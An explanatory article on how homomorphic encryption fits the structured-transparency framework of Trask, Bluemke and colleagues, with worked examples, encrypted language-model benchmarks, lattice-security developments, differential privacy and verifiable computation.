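# Homomorphic encryption in the structured-transparency framework of Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020)

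## The 2020 framework and its five goals

Structured transparency means enforcing predetermined rules about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the count, but nobody learns how anyone else voted. Homomorphic encryption (HE), a much newer tool for the same purpose, lets someone without the secret key compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result that only the keyholder can read.

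In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) set out a general framework for tools such as homomorphic encryption (HE). The framework rests on the view that the trade-off between using sensitive data and keeping it private, as with medical research and medical records, is less fundamental than people often assume, and that newer tools can reduce it. It has five goals: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance. HE comes under input privacy.

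### Origins of the framework

Andrew Trask and Emma Bluemke contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe. The five worked at the University of Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, the Centre for the Governance of AI (then also part of the university) and OpenMined, a community that builds open-source privacy software. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed the name "structured transparency". In his later essay *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler also applies the term to plain administrative controls, such as a cap on the number of queries an agency may make.

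Some of the 2020 paper's argument, including its example of a bomb-sniffing dog, goes back to a talk on surveillance that Garfinkel gave in San Francisco in 2018. A police officer who suspects a bomb in a bag can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer ideally learns only whether the bag contains a bomb. The bag's owner can also hear whether the dog barked, which makes it hard for the officer to lie about the search.

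Parts of the vocabulary also predate the framework. Trask and colleagues cite a 2014 cryptography article with "input private" in its title. For flow governance, they refer readers to "policy enforcement" in the United Nations handbook on privacy-preserving techniques, which Trask helped to write.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues take their idea of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. She restated the idea in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), which lists what such a norm must specify: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions on passing it along. On this account, people can share information without losing privacy if they follow the norms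 of the setting, as when a tenant shows a landlord proof of income.

Trask and colleagues leave open which information flows are right, because communities with different values will answer that question differently. They focus instead on how to enforce a flow that people want. For example, the designers of a voting system might decide that every vote should count, that the public should know the true total, and that nobody should know how anyone else voted. The secret ballot is a means to those ends.

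### Why shared information escapes control

Trask and colleagues call the basic difficulty the copy problem. Whoever receives a copy of some information can usually do anything with it that a computer can do. Laws may punish misuse afterwards, but no technical barrier prevents it. The entertainment industry tried to block copying with software that controls how customers use songs and films. OpenMined's teaching post *Limitations of Information Flows* explains why this approach works badly. Computers work by making copies, so software that blocks copying has to be very invasive, and it gives a central authority power over other people's devices.

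The bundling problem makes copying worse. It is often hard to share one fact without sharing others, either because the format keeps them together or because nobody would believe the fact alone. A driver's licence shows the second difficulty. A doorkeeper needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to come in, but the card also carries a name, an address and a height. If the customer cut out the date of birth and showed only that, the other details would stay private, but the doorkeeper would have no reason to believe it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) points out that the doorkeeper has to compare the other details on the card with the person holding it.

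A third party could guard against both problems, but someone would then have to oversee the third party, which is called the recursive oversight problem. OpenMined illustrates it with a student who uses medical records for research. The supervisor cannot see what happens on the student's computer, so the supervisor keeps the records and has the student work on the supervisor's machine. The supervisor can then misuse the records. The university could watch the supervisor, but it would need an overseer too, and each new overseer would know more than the last.

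A revision of March 2024 adds a fourth difficulty, the edit problem, and a new abstract. Drexler, Teddy Collins, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac join the original five authors. The new abstract presents the copy problem as central and bundling, editing and recursive enforcement (the new name for recursive oversight) as amplifying it. Bluemke and colleagues had defined the edit problem a year earlier: if the holder of some information alters it before passing it on, the recipient has no way to tell. The 2020 text does not name this problem, although its two verification goals already address it.

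### Three kinds of flow

An information flow is the path that information takes from those who supply it, through any computation, to those who receive the result. Trask and colleagues distinguish three kinds, in order of increasing difficulty.

A messaging flow carries information from one party to another without changing it. Sealed envelopes and encrypted messaging work well enough for most such flows, unless the message includes other information the sender would rather not share.

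In a service-provider flow, an outside party computes something and returns the answer to the owner of the data. Doctor's visits and film recommendations both work this way. Before the newer cryptography, the provider nearly always had to see the inputs to produce the output, so the customer had to trust the provider.

An aggregation flow adds a further complication because the party that gathers the data wants to learn something from it, such as an average over many people or a single name. Garfinkel gave an example of the second kind, in which someone robs three banks and the police want to know whose phone made calls near all three. The traditional method is to collect the records of every nearby phone mast, which cover tens of thousands of people, and search them. In 2014, researchers showed how to extract only the names that appear in all three sets of records, so the police might see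 the details of only one or two people.

### The five goals

**Input privacy** means that those who carry out a computation learn neither its inputs nor its intermediate values. The formal definition in the 2020 paper also bars them from learning the outputs, except any output meant for them. Trask and colleagues illustrate all five goals with a letter. The envelope provides input privacy because the postal service processes the letter by carrying it, without reading it.

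**Output privacy** means that the recipient of a result cannot use it to infer further facts about the inputs. In the letter example, the writer achieves this by leaving sensitive matters out of the text. An envelope does not help, because the recipient is supposed to open it.

Input privacy can hold while output privacy fails. Suppose a hospital lets a researcher ask for the mean weight of newborns, and input privacy holds because the computer that works out the answer never sees a readable record. The researcher gets a mean of 3,400 grams for 100 babies, then asks again about the same babies less one and gets 3,410. The totals are 340,000 and 337,590 grams, so the missing baby weighed 2,410. The two answers revealed this weight without anyone breaking the encryption, and only a limit on the answers, such as added noise, would have prevented it. Output privacy can also hold without input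 privacy, as when a statistics office blurs its published tables so that readers learn nothing about any one household, but its own staff hold every form.

Even with privacy on both sides, the recipient has little reason to believe the result. Someone could have supplied false data or run the wrong program, and this is harder to discover when more of the process is hidden. The driver's licence example shows the same problem, because the details that the customer would like to hide are the ones that make the date of birth credible. Tax auditors face it too, since they can ordinarily check a company's accounts only by reading them.

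**Input verification** lets the recipient check that the inputs came from a trusted source or have a stated property, such as a date within a given range. A signature on a letter serves this purpose.

**Output verification** lets the recipient check properties of the computation, such as whether the agreed program ran. In the letter example, this is the wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the contents on the way. The seal differs only slightly from the signature, and Trask and colleagues concede that the two kinds of verification can merge when little or no computation takes place. The difference is clearer when a machine does substantial processing. For example, a bank could run genuine income records through a different credit-scoring program from the one it had promised to use.

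**Flow governance** guarantees everyone with a stake in the information that the flow will keep to its intended use, which depends on who has the authority to change it. In the letter comparison, the letter now travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. This is the weakest part of the comparison, since a safe is much like a stronger envelope. The paper's other example, a multi-key deposit box, is better because no keyholder can open it alone.

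Few information flows need all five goals. Detailed readings from smart electricity meters can help to save energy, but they can also reveal when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching. Trask and colleagues judge that input privacy, output privacy and flow governance would be enough for these readings, because nobody has a reason to falsify the data. That seems right for research into energy use, but less clearly so when the readings determine a household's bill. For credit scoring, Trask and colleagues also want verification, so that banks can trust what customers submit and outside auditors can test the scoring program for fairness without making it public.

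### The tools, and the place of homomorphic encryption

The table shows the five tools most relevant to HE's place in the framework and the goal that Trask and colleagues list each one under.

| Tool | What it does | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (HE) | Lets someone without the secret key compute on ciphertexts (data in encrypted form) and obtain an encrypted result | Input privacy |
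| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) | Lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs from one another | Input privacy, and again under flow governance |
| Secure enclave | Hides data from a machine's operator inside a hardware-protected area of the processor, and can prove which software it runs | Input privacy |
| Differential privacy | Adds calibrated noise to results, so that one person's data changes them only within a stated bound | Output privacy |
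| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else | Input verification |

Output verification is missing from the last column because Trask, Bluemke and colleagues name no particular tool for it. In 2018, Garfinkel had described one that Joshua Kroll proposed in 2016, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without publishing an approved procedure, that an agency is still following it.

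The 2020 paper devotes very little space to HE. It lists HE fourth among ten input-privacy tools, in a list that begins with public-key cryptography and ends with secure enclaves. One later sentence compares HE, which "requires heavy computation even for relatively simple information flows", with MPC, which needs less computation but more messages between the parties. Bluemke and colleagues repeated that sentence almost unchanged in 2023.

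The most important claim for HE that Trask and colleagues make is that input-privacy tools in general can, in theory, allow service-provider flows with no trusted third party, which was impossible before. This would weaken a company's case that it needs a copy of its customers' data to serve them. An appendix gives the example of a customer who encrypts a document, sends it to a cloud service for translation, and gets back an encrypted translation that the service could never read. The appendix does not mention HE at this point, but HE is designed for this kind of computation on encrypted data.

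### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Trask and colleagues say the copy problem "can never truly be solved" and arguably should not be. The tools reduce how often anyone has to hand over a readable copy, but only law and custom restrain someone who already has one.

The tools also stop working where the digital part of an information flow ends. Cryptography cannot hide a pickup address from the taxi driver who has to go there. A harder case in the appendix comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers discussed apps that would keep infected people out of nursing homes. Turning someone away at the door reveals to everyone in the queue that the person is infected, and bystanders had assaulted people they took for carriers. The suggested remedy is to make the app refuse so many healthy visitors that nine in ten refusals are false alarms, and to have those visitors check again in private.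 This gives infected people deniability but greatly inconveniences everyone else, and Trask, Bluemke and colleagues take care not to endorse such apps.

Their last reservation is that the tools are "morally agnostic". A company could train a program on people's browsing in perfectly encrypted form, add differential privacy, and use what it learned to manipulate them without breaking any privacy guarantee. Contextual integrity requires a flow of information to suit its setting, so in principle it should rule out such a case, but there is no consensus that it gives clear answers. Diamantis (2025) argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that as a legal standard it would leave judges so much room for interpretation that companies with money and practised lawyers would generally win. He offers no alternative theory and allows that the others may be worse. If he is right about the courts,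 these tools could often enforce the rules that companies collecting data prefer.

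## How homomorphic encryption provides input privacy

Homomorphic encryption provides input privacy because the server computes on a customer's encrypted data without ever holding the secret key.

### The four operations

An HE scheme consists of four procedures. Key generation produces a secret key, which the customer keeps, and usually some evaluation keys that the server needs for its work. Encryption (Enc) turns a plaintext x into a ciphertext and mixes in fresh randomness, so that two encryptions of the same x look different. Evaluation (Eval) takes a function f and a ciphertext and produces a new ciphertext. Decryption (Dec) uses the secret key to recover a plaintext. The scheme is correct for f if, for every x,

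Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

In words, computing on the ciphertext and then decrypting gives the same answer as computing on the plaintext.

A useless scheme could also meet this condition. Eval could attach a description of f to the ciphertext, and Dec could then decrypt x and compute f, so the customer would do all the computation. Cryptographers therefore also require compactness, which means the size of the result and the effort of decrypting it must not grow with the complexity of f.

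Several older systems meet the condition for some functions. LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption* lists RSA, which allows any number of multiplications, Paillier, which allows any number of additions, and Boneh–Goh–Nissim, which allows any number of additions but only one multiplication. A fully homomorphic scheme allows any number of both, which is enough to compute any program that runs for a fixed number of steps. Adding two bits and keeping only whether the total is odd gives the logical operation XOR, multiplying them gives AND, and any such program can be built from XOR, AND and the constant 1.

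Together, the four procedures let a service provider process a customer's data without a trusted third party, which Trask and colleagues regard as the main promise of input-privacy tools. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, describe this process for a language model. The customer's computer splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, encrypts the lists and sends them with the evaluation keys. The server runs the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result, without further action by the customer. The server cannot read the result because it is always encrypted under the same key as the input, as OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* stresses.

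Fan and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the agreed computation but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A server that ran a different computation would still learn nothing about the prompt, but the customer might get a wrong answer.

### A worked example with small numbers

In 2010, Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published a scheme that uses only ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the customer picks a small random number r and a large random number q and computes

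c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt, the customer computes (c mod p) mod 2, which means dividing c by p and checking whether the remainder is odd. The division removes pq and leaves m + 2r, which is called the noise. Since 2r is even, the noise is odd exactly when m is 1.

Suppose p is 1001 and remainders run from 0 to 1000. Numbers this small give no security, because an attacker could try every possible p instantly. The customer encrypts the bit 1 twice, first with r = 3 and q = 57 and then with r = 5 and q = 42. The server, which does not know p, adds and multiplies the two ciphertexts.

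| Ciphertext | Value | Remainder | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encryption of 1 | 57,064 | 7 | 1 |
| Second encryption of 1 | 42,053 | 11 | 1 |
| Their sum | 99,117 | 18 | 0 (correct: 1 XOR 1 = 0) |
| Their product | 2,399,712,392 | 77 | 1 (correct: 1 AND 1 = 1) |
| The product squared | about 5.76 × 10¹⁸ | 924 | 0 (wrong: 1 AND 1 = 1) |

The random number r keeps p secret. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and an attacker who collected a few could find p by computing their greatest common divisor, which takes almost no time even for very large numbers.

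### Noise and bootstrapping

Decryption fails in the last row of the table because the noise is larger than the key, p = 1001. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise (7 + 11 = 18), and multiplying them multiplies it (7 × 11 = 77). Squaring the product raises the noise to 77 × 77 = 5,929. Dividing by p then removes five extra multiples of p and leaves 924, which is even although 5,929 is odd. The published scheme centres its remainders on zero, which lowers the noise limit to half of p, but decryption can still fail when the noise exceeds that limit.

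A larger p only postpones the failure. Ten successive squarings turn a noise of 10 into a number with 1,025 digits, and p would have to be even larger. The customer would also need to know in advance how many successive multiplications the server would perform.

Gentry had found a way round this in 2009, which he called bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a computation, so a server can run it under encryption. The customer gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. When the noise in a ciphertext nears the limit, the server uses the encrypted key to run the decryption procedure homomorphically. This produces a new encryption of the same bit. Decryption removes the old noise, so the only noise in the new ciphertext comes from running the procedure. The server sees neither the bit nor the key, and it can repeat the step as often as the computation requires.

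Bootstrapping works only if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption procedure and at least one more operation before the noise grows too large for correct decryption. Gentry's first scheme could not do this until he simplified its decryption. The server must also bootstrap a ciphertext while it still decrypts correctly. Bootstrapping the last ciphertext in the table would give a fresh encryption of the wrong bit. If the copy of the secret key is encrypted under that same key, as it usually is, the scheme's security also depends on the assumption that publishing such a copy is safe.

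### Language models under encryption

Recent work on language models mostly uses CKKS, a scheme that computes on approximate decimal numbers instead of bits, so the correctness condition holds only approximately. CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext and operates on all of them at once. In *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers.

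CKKS can add, multiply and shift numbers, but a language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots. Fan and colleagues replace these with polynomials, which are accurate only over a range fixed in advance. When they ran the model with these polynomials but without encryption, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly from 12.67 to 12.79. Their paper has a placeholder instead of a perplexity figure for the encrypted model, but three encrypted test runs produced the expected next token.

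Their system, Themis, runs Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically divides encrypted computations among several graphics processors (GPUs) and was tested on the same model. The table also includes two earlier systems from Fan and colleagues' comparison. MOAI runs the much smaller BERT-base, and the other system runs Llama-2-7B with only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens encrypted.

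| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAI | BERT-base | 128 | 1 H200 | 141.3 s |
| Llama-2 system | Llama-2-7B | 128 | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

The Llama-3 times cover only the processing of the prompt, which is enough to choose one new token. A hundred-word answer would need more than a hundred further passes through the model. *Cachemir* addresses these later passes by keeping encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, so the server doesn't have to recompute them. Themis's time also excludes the work done on the customer's own computer.

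In Themis, the server holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in readable form, and only the prompt and everything computed from it are encrypted. TurboFHE's worked example also multiplies encrypted data by readable weights. This arrangement suits a company that runs its own model for customers. If the weights also had to be hidden from the server, each of these multiplications would involve two ciphertexts and require an extra, computationally intensive step.

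Even when the server can read the weights, it has to spend time converting them into a form that it can multiply with ciphertexts. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier system, THOR, to Llama-3-8B, preparing the weights took almost two thirds of the time spent on matrix multiplication. Themis reuses the converted weights, which is a large part of why it takes 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 for the adapted THOR. Bootstrapping takes less time, about a fifth of the total for a typical layer of Themis.

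Fan and colleagues don't report how long the same task takes without encryption, so this comparison is a rough estimate. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which an H100 can read from its memory in about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 128 tokens takes less time than that. If an unencrypted run takes 20 milliseconds in practice, TurboFHE on one H100 is about 4,700 times slower and Themis about 18,000 times slower.

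HE still requires heavy computation compared with unencrypted computing, as Trask and colleagues remarked in 2020. OpenMined's claim that important machine-learning algorithms "have become efficient" under HE was too optimistic, at least for language models. But the 2020 remark is no longer a good guide to what HE can do. THOR's developers reported 602 seconds for BERT-base on an A100, an older GPU, and TurboFHE runs THOR's program on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds. Trask and colleagues also complained that the field lacked general-purpose software. That gap has narrowed, since Themis is open-source and TurboFHE automates the division of work that programmers previously had to arrange by hand. A wait of 20 to 90 seconds for one token is far too long for a chatbot, but it might be acceptable for a single yes-or-no judgement on a short medical note, if a small model is good enough for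 the task.

### Whom each tool requires people to trust

HE, secure multi-party computation (MPC) and secure enclaves can all hide data from whoever processes it, but they differ in overhead and in how they fail.

In MPC, the parties compute on pieces of the data. OpenMined gives the example of splitting 5 into −1 and 6 and giving one piece to each of two people. Neither piece reveals anything about the 5. If each person doubles their piece, the results, −2 and 12, add up to 10. Steps like this take little work, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and running a language model takes an enormous number of multiplications. Fan and colleagues identify this traffic, and the need for everyone to stay online, as the main drawbacks of MPC. With HE, the customer sends one message and receives one back, although the ciphertexts and evaluation keys are large.

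In secure multi-party computation (MPC), a customer who splits data between two outside companies has to trust them not to combine the pieces. The customer can avoid this by acting as one of the parties, but must then take part throughout the computation. Some systems use homomorphic encryption for certain steps within an MPC protocol.

An enclave needs far less extra computation than HE and far fewer messages than MPC because the processor works on readable data inside its protected area. But the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer to have designed the protection well and to have kept safe the keys its attestations depend on (attestations are signed statements that identify the software inside). Outsiders can inspect very little of the design or how the keys are kept.

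HE relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, rather than on trust in the server's owner or the maker of its hardware. Anyone with the skill can study that problem. But the server must receive a copy of all the data in encrypted form. If someone later found a fast way to solve the problem, the server's owner could decrypt any old ciphertexts they had kept, and no software update could protect them.

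### The lattice assumption and the results of November 2026

For the main HE schemes, including CKKS, that problem is ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE). In the simpler learning with errors (LWE) problem, an attacker sees many linear equations in a secret list of numbers, each with a small random error added. School algebra would find the secret if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them. Ring-LWE generates the equations from one another by a fixed pattern, so that one row of n numbers represents n equations, where n is called the degree. The pattern makes ciphertexts much smaller and computation much faster, but it might help an attacker. Cryptographers call problems like Ring-LWE structured-lattice problems because solving them amounts to finding a particular point in a lattice (a regular, many-dimensional grid) that has this extra pattern.

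Some cryptographers already distrusted structured lattices. Daniel J. Bernstein argued on his cr.yp.to blog in June 2026 that "no expert today would advocate relying on ideal lattices", the structured kind that Gentry used for his first scheme. He added that a well-known 2012 proof that Ring-LWE is hard assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard. If he is right, the proof gives little reassurance, but that is not in itself an attack on Ring-LWE.

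On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that attacks certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. For a fixed number of components, its running time grows as n to the power of a multiple of log n, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. Shortly before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the attack was impractical. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a more cautious update that Aaronson added after seeing the paper. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of components, so the effect on actual encryption may depend heavily on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

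The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment mainly concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for key exchange and digital signatures. CIRG found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

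CIRG does not mention homomorphic encryption, and its conclusion about the two standards can't be assumed to hold for HE, because the attack's advantage grows with the degree n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, whereas Themis and *Cachemir* both use a degree of 65,536, and Ring-LWE has only one component. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the size of the errors and the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps round) strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. HE uses a far larger modulus than the standards do. These differences do not show that HE is insecure. CIRG's formula leaves out constants and smaller terms, so putting 65,536 into it does not give how much computation an attack would take, and any attack of this kind would need a large quantum computer.

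CIRG also mentions some recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, but it does not estimate their practical effect. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that the weaknesses they reported to the US government in current internet cryptography are unrelated to the lattice papers.

*An Intro to Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Engineers*, by Sunscreen, a company that develops HE tools, presents resistance to quantum computers as a benefit of HE. The results weaken that claim for schemes that rest on Ring-LWE, whose resistance now needs to be reassessed at the sizes HE uses.

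If the assessment went badly, HE's designers would have alternatives. Stehling's master's thesis, *Homomorphic Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), had already examined how to convert Ring-LWE schemes to Module-LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM. Module-LWE keeps the degree fixed and gains security by adding components. Designers could also drop the algebraic structure altogether and use plain LWE, for which Anthropic reported no better attack. This would make ciphertexts larger and computation slower, and HE already takes at least 20 seconds to produce one token from a small model.

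## What homomorphic encryption leaves to other tools

Homomorphic encryption (HE) helps with input privacy but does little for the framework's other four goals, as a small survey shows. A teacher wants to know the average age of the 1,000 students on a course. The students encrypt their ages with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data but not to decrypt it. A server adds up the ciphertexts. The teacher, who holds the matching secret key, decrypts the total and divides it by 1,000.

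### Output privacy

OpenMined uses a survey like this to illustrate the kind of attack that revealed the newborn's weight. Suppose the average age is 27. The teacher repeats the survey without you, and the average of the other 999 students is 26.98. All 1,000 ages add up to 27,000 and the other 999 add up to about 26,953, so you are about 47. (OpenMined's post mistakenly says 20.) Again, encrypting every answer does not prevent this. In a second version, the teacher needs only one survey. They pretend to be the other 999 students, encrypt 999 invented ages, and subtract those from the total.

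Differential privacy prevents both attacks by adding random noise to the answer. Roth, Noble and colleagues (2019), in *Honeycrisp*, a system for collecting statistics from phones, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure f is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases d₁ and d₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set R of possible results,

Pr[f(d₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(d₂) ∈ R]

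The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect a result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with your true age in the data as with any other age.

The usual way to meet this definition is to draw noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the most that one record can change the exact answer, divided by ε. If ages run from 0 to 100 and the number of students is fixed at 1,000, replacing one student moves the average by at most 100/1,000, or 0.1. An ε of 1 therefore needs noise of scale 0.1. The published average will be within 0.3 years of the true one about 95% of the time. But to work out your age, the teacher has to multiply the averages by about 1,000, which multiplies the noise too, so comparing the two surveys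 would give an age that is wrong by about 150 years on average.

This noise is separate from the noise inside an HE ciphertext, which protects the encryption and isn't matched to anyone's effect on the answer.

A teacher who adds the noise can still learn the exact total, either by decrypting it before adding the noise or by choosing the noise in advance and subtracting it afterwards. The server can instead encrypt a random number and add it to the encrypted total. The server then knows the noise but can't read the total, and the teacher can read only the noisy total.

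This arrangement fails if the server adds too little noise or tells the teacher what noise it added. *Achieving Differential Privacy in Secure Multiparty Data Aggregation Protocols on Star Networks* combines HE with secret sharing to deal with an aggregator that tries to reduce the noise. In Honeycrisp, a small committee of randomly chosen devices decrypts the total and adds the noise inside a secure multi-party computation (MPC), so nobody sees the exact total.

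Each student could also add noise before sending an age, as OpenMined suggests, and then nobody would have to trust the server. But for the same ε of 1, every student would need noise of scale 100, and the average would be about 32 times as noisy. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) describes secure computation as a way to bridge the gap between adding noise once, which normally requires a trusted party to hold the raw data, and adding it on every device. HE contributes to output privacy by allowing noise to be added once, the more accurate method, without anyone holding readable data.

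Differential privacy protects only the output of a computation, so the raw data needs separate protection. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in a 2023 draft that a leak of the raw data would nullify the privacy guarantee. The current version is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

Privacy losses also add up. Two answers with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together have a parameter of at most ε₁ + ε₂. If the teacher ran the full survey 100 times with fresh noise and averaged the answers, most of the noise would cancel. A teacher who knew everyone else's age could then estimate yours with an average error of about 11 years. The usual remedy is a privacy budget, which sets a limit on the total ε and allows no more answers once that limit is reached.

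A fixed budget can't support daily questions forever, and Roth and colleagues report that Apple refilled its budget every day to deal with this. In Honeycrisp, the analyst submits a guess, and the system releases a new figure only if the guess is wrong by more than a noisy threshold. It therefore uses most of its budget on days when the data has changed. Roth and colleagues estimate that Honeycrisp could run for up to ten years on a budget that a comparable system with noise on every device would use up in 91 days.

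### Input verification

HE doesn't stop people from encrypting false data. A student who encrypts 50,000 instead of 50 raises the average by almost 50 years. The server can't spot the error because it can't read the ciphertext, and the teacher sees only the total.

Digital signatures solve part of the problem. A student signs a ciphertext with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the server accepts only ciphertexts signed by students on the class list, the teacher can no longer invent 999 of them. But as OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains, changing a signed file invalidates its signature, so the students' signatures can't verify the computed total. A student can also sign a ciphertext that contains a false age.

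A student can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the age they encrypted is a number from 0 to 100 without revealing it. One way is to write the age as seven binary digits, encrypt each digit, and prove that every digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Seven digits allow numbers up to 127, so the student also proves that 100 minus the age fits in seven digits.

Honeycrisp uses range proofs of this kind. Each device sends one with its encrypted record, and the server checks it before adding the record to the total. Roth and colleagues estimate that in a system with a billion devices, most would need about a minute of computation and 1.2 megabytes of traffic per query.

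A 30-year-old student could still pass a range proof with an encrypted age of 60. To prevent this, a public registry could sign each student's date of birth, and the student could prove that the encrypted age matches the signed date. The teacher would then have to trust the registry, because no proof can show that it recorded the right date.

Trask and colleagues also list "input privacy techniques with active security" among the tools for input verification. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) distinguish passive corruption, where dishonest parties follow the protocol but pool what they see, from active corruption, where they may do anything. In cryptography, a technique with active security keeps its guarantees even under active corruption. OpenMined gives the example of an election in which every voter could check that the encrypted count included their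 vote, though it calls this extremely challenging at the scale of a real election. Active security can force people to follow the protocol, but it can't by itself ensure that the information they enter is true.

### Output verification

A server can run a different function from the agreed one and still return a valid ciphertext. It could leave some students out, or encrypt the number 27,000 and return that. It could also add together 1,000 copies of your ciphertext and ignore everyone else's, so that the teacher's "average" would be your age. The noise of scale 0.1 would hardly disguise it, because that scale is chosen for an average in which each student counts only once. Roth and colleagues warn of a similar attack, in which the server invents participants who copy a chosen user's ciphertext. Honeycrisp therefore includes a protocol for checking that the server counts each user exactly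 once.

Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) point out in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* that a dishonest server can sometimes even find the secret key. In the whole-number scheme with the key 1001, for example, any even number below 1001 decrypts to 0, and any even number between 1001 and 2002 decrypts to 1. A server could return such numbers as results and learn how they decrypted, perhaps from the customer's complaints about wrong answers. It could find the key in about ten tries. So if the server can see how the customer reacts, input privacy can also depend on checking the output.

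Verifiable HE adds a procedure, Verify, that accepts or rejects a result before the customer relies on it. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines a scheme as complete if the customer always accepts a correct result, and sound if the customer rejects an incorrect one with overwhelming probability. The main approach uses a SNARK, a proof that is much quicker to check than repeating the computation, at least for large computations. The server proves that its ciphertext is the result of applying the agreed function to the submitted ciphertexts. Since the proof concerns only ciphertexts, checking it doesn't require the secret key.

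These proofs take a lot of computation because SNARKs and HE normally use different kinds of arithmetic, so the proof system has to reproduce each HE operation in many small steps. The rounding that keeps HE noise under control is especially hard to prove. In *Northstar*, Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues (2026) timed one encrypted NAND gate, a logical operation on two bits, including the bootstrapping that follows it. The gate takes 71 milliseconds to run and 7.31 seconds to prove, about 100 times as long. The table compares Northstar with a system from the encryption company Zama and two versions of a third system, HasteBoots. The figures for Zama and the second version of HasteBoots come from earlier work, so the times are only roughly comparable.

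| System | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zama | 25 min | 4 ms | 0.2 MB |
| HasteBoots, version 1 | 3.25 s | 227 ms | 162.5 MB |
| HasteBoots, version 2 | 106 s | 4.6 ms | 4.9 MB |
| Northstar | 7.31 s | 32 ms | 0.84 MB |

Checking Northstar's proof takes almost half as long as running the gate again, so a customer who has all the inputs would gain little from the proof for a single gate. The gain should be greater for long computations, and for customers who can't repeat the work because the server uses a private model. For those customers, as Cascudo and colleagues acknowledge, the proof would also have to hide the model, which their system doesn't yet do.

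Cascudo and colleagues worked with CKKS, the scheme that recent encrypted language models use. They tested three small neural networks with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and 2 outputs, each classifying 4,096 encrypted samples at once. The part of the proof that checks the noise-control steps took from 84 seconds to almost 6 minutes on a single processor thread. They estimated the time for the rest from measurements of its components, and concluded that a full proof would take minutes. Another part of the proof takes up about 160 megabytes, and they have not yet measured how much computation it takes to check the full proof. The networks are tiny compared with the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B, and they require only two successive multiplications of ciphertexts.

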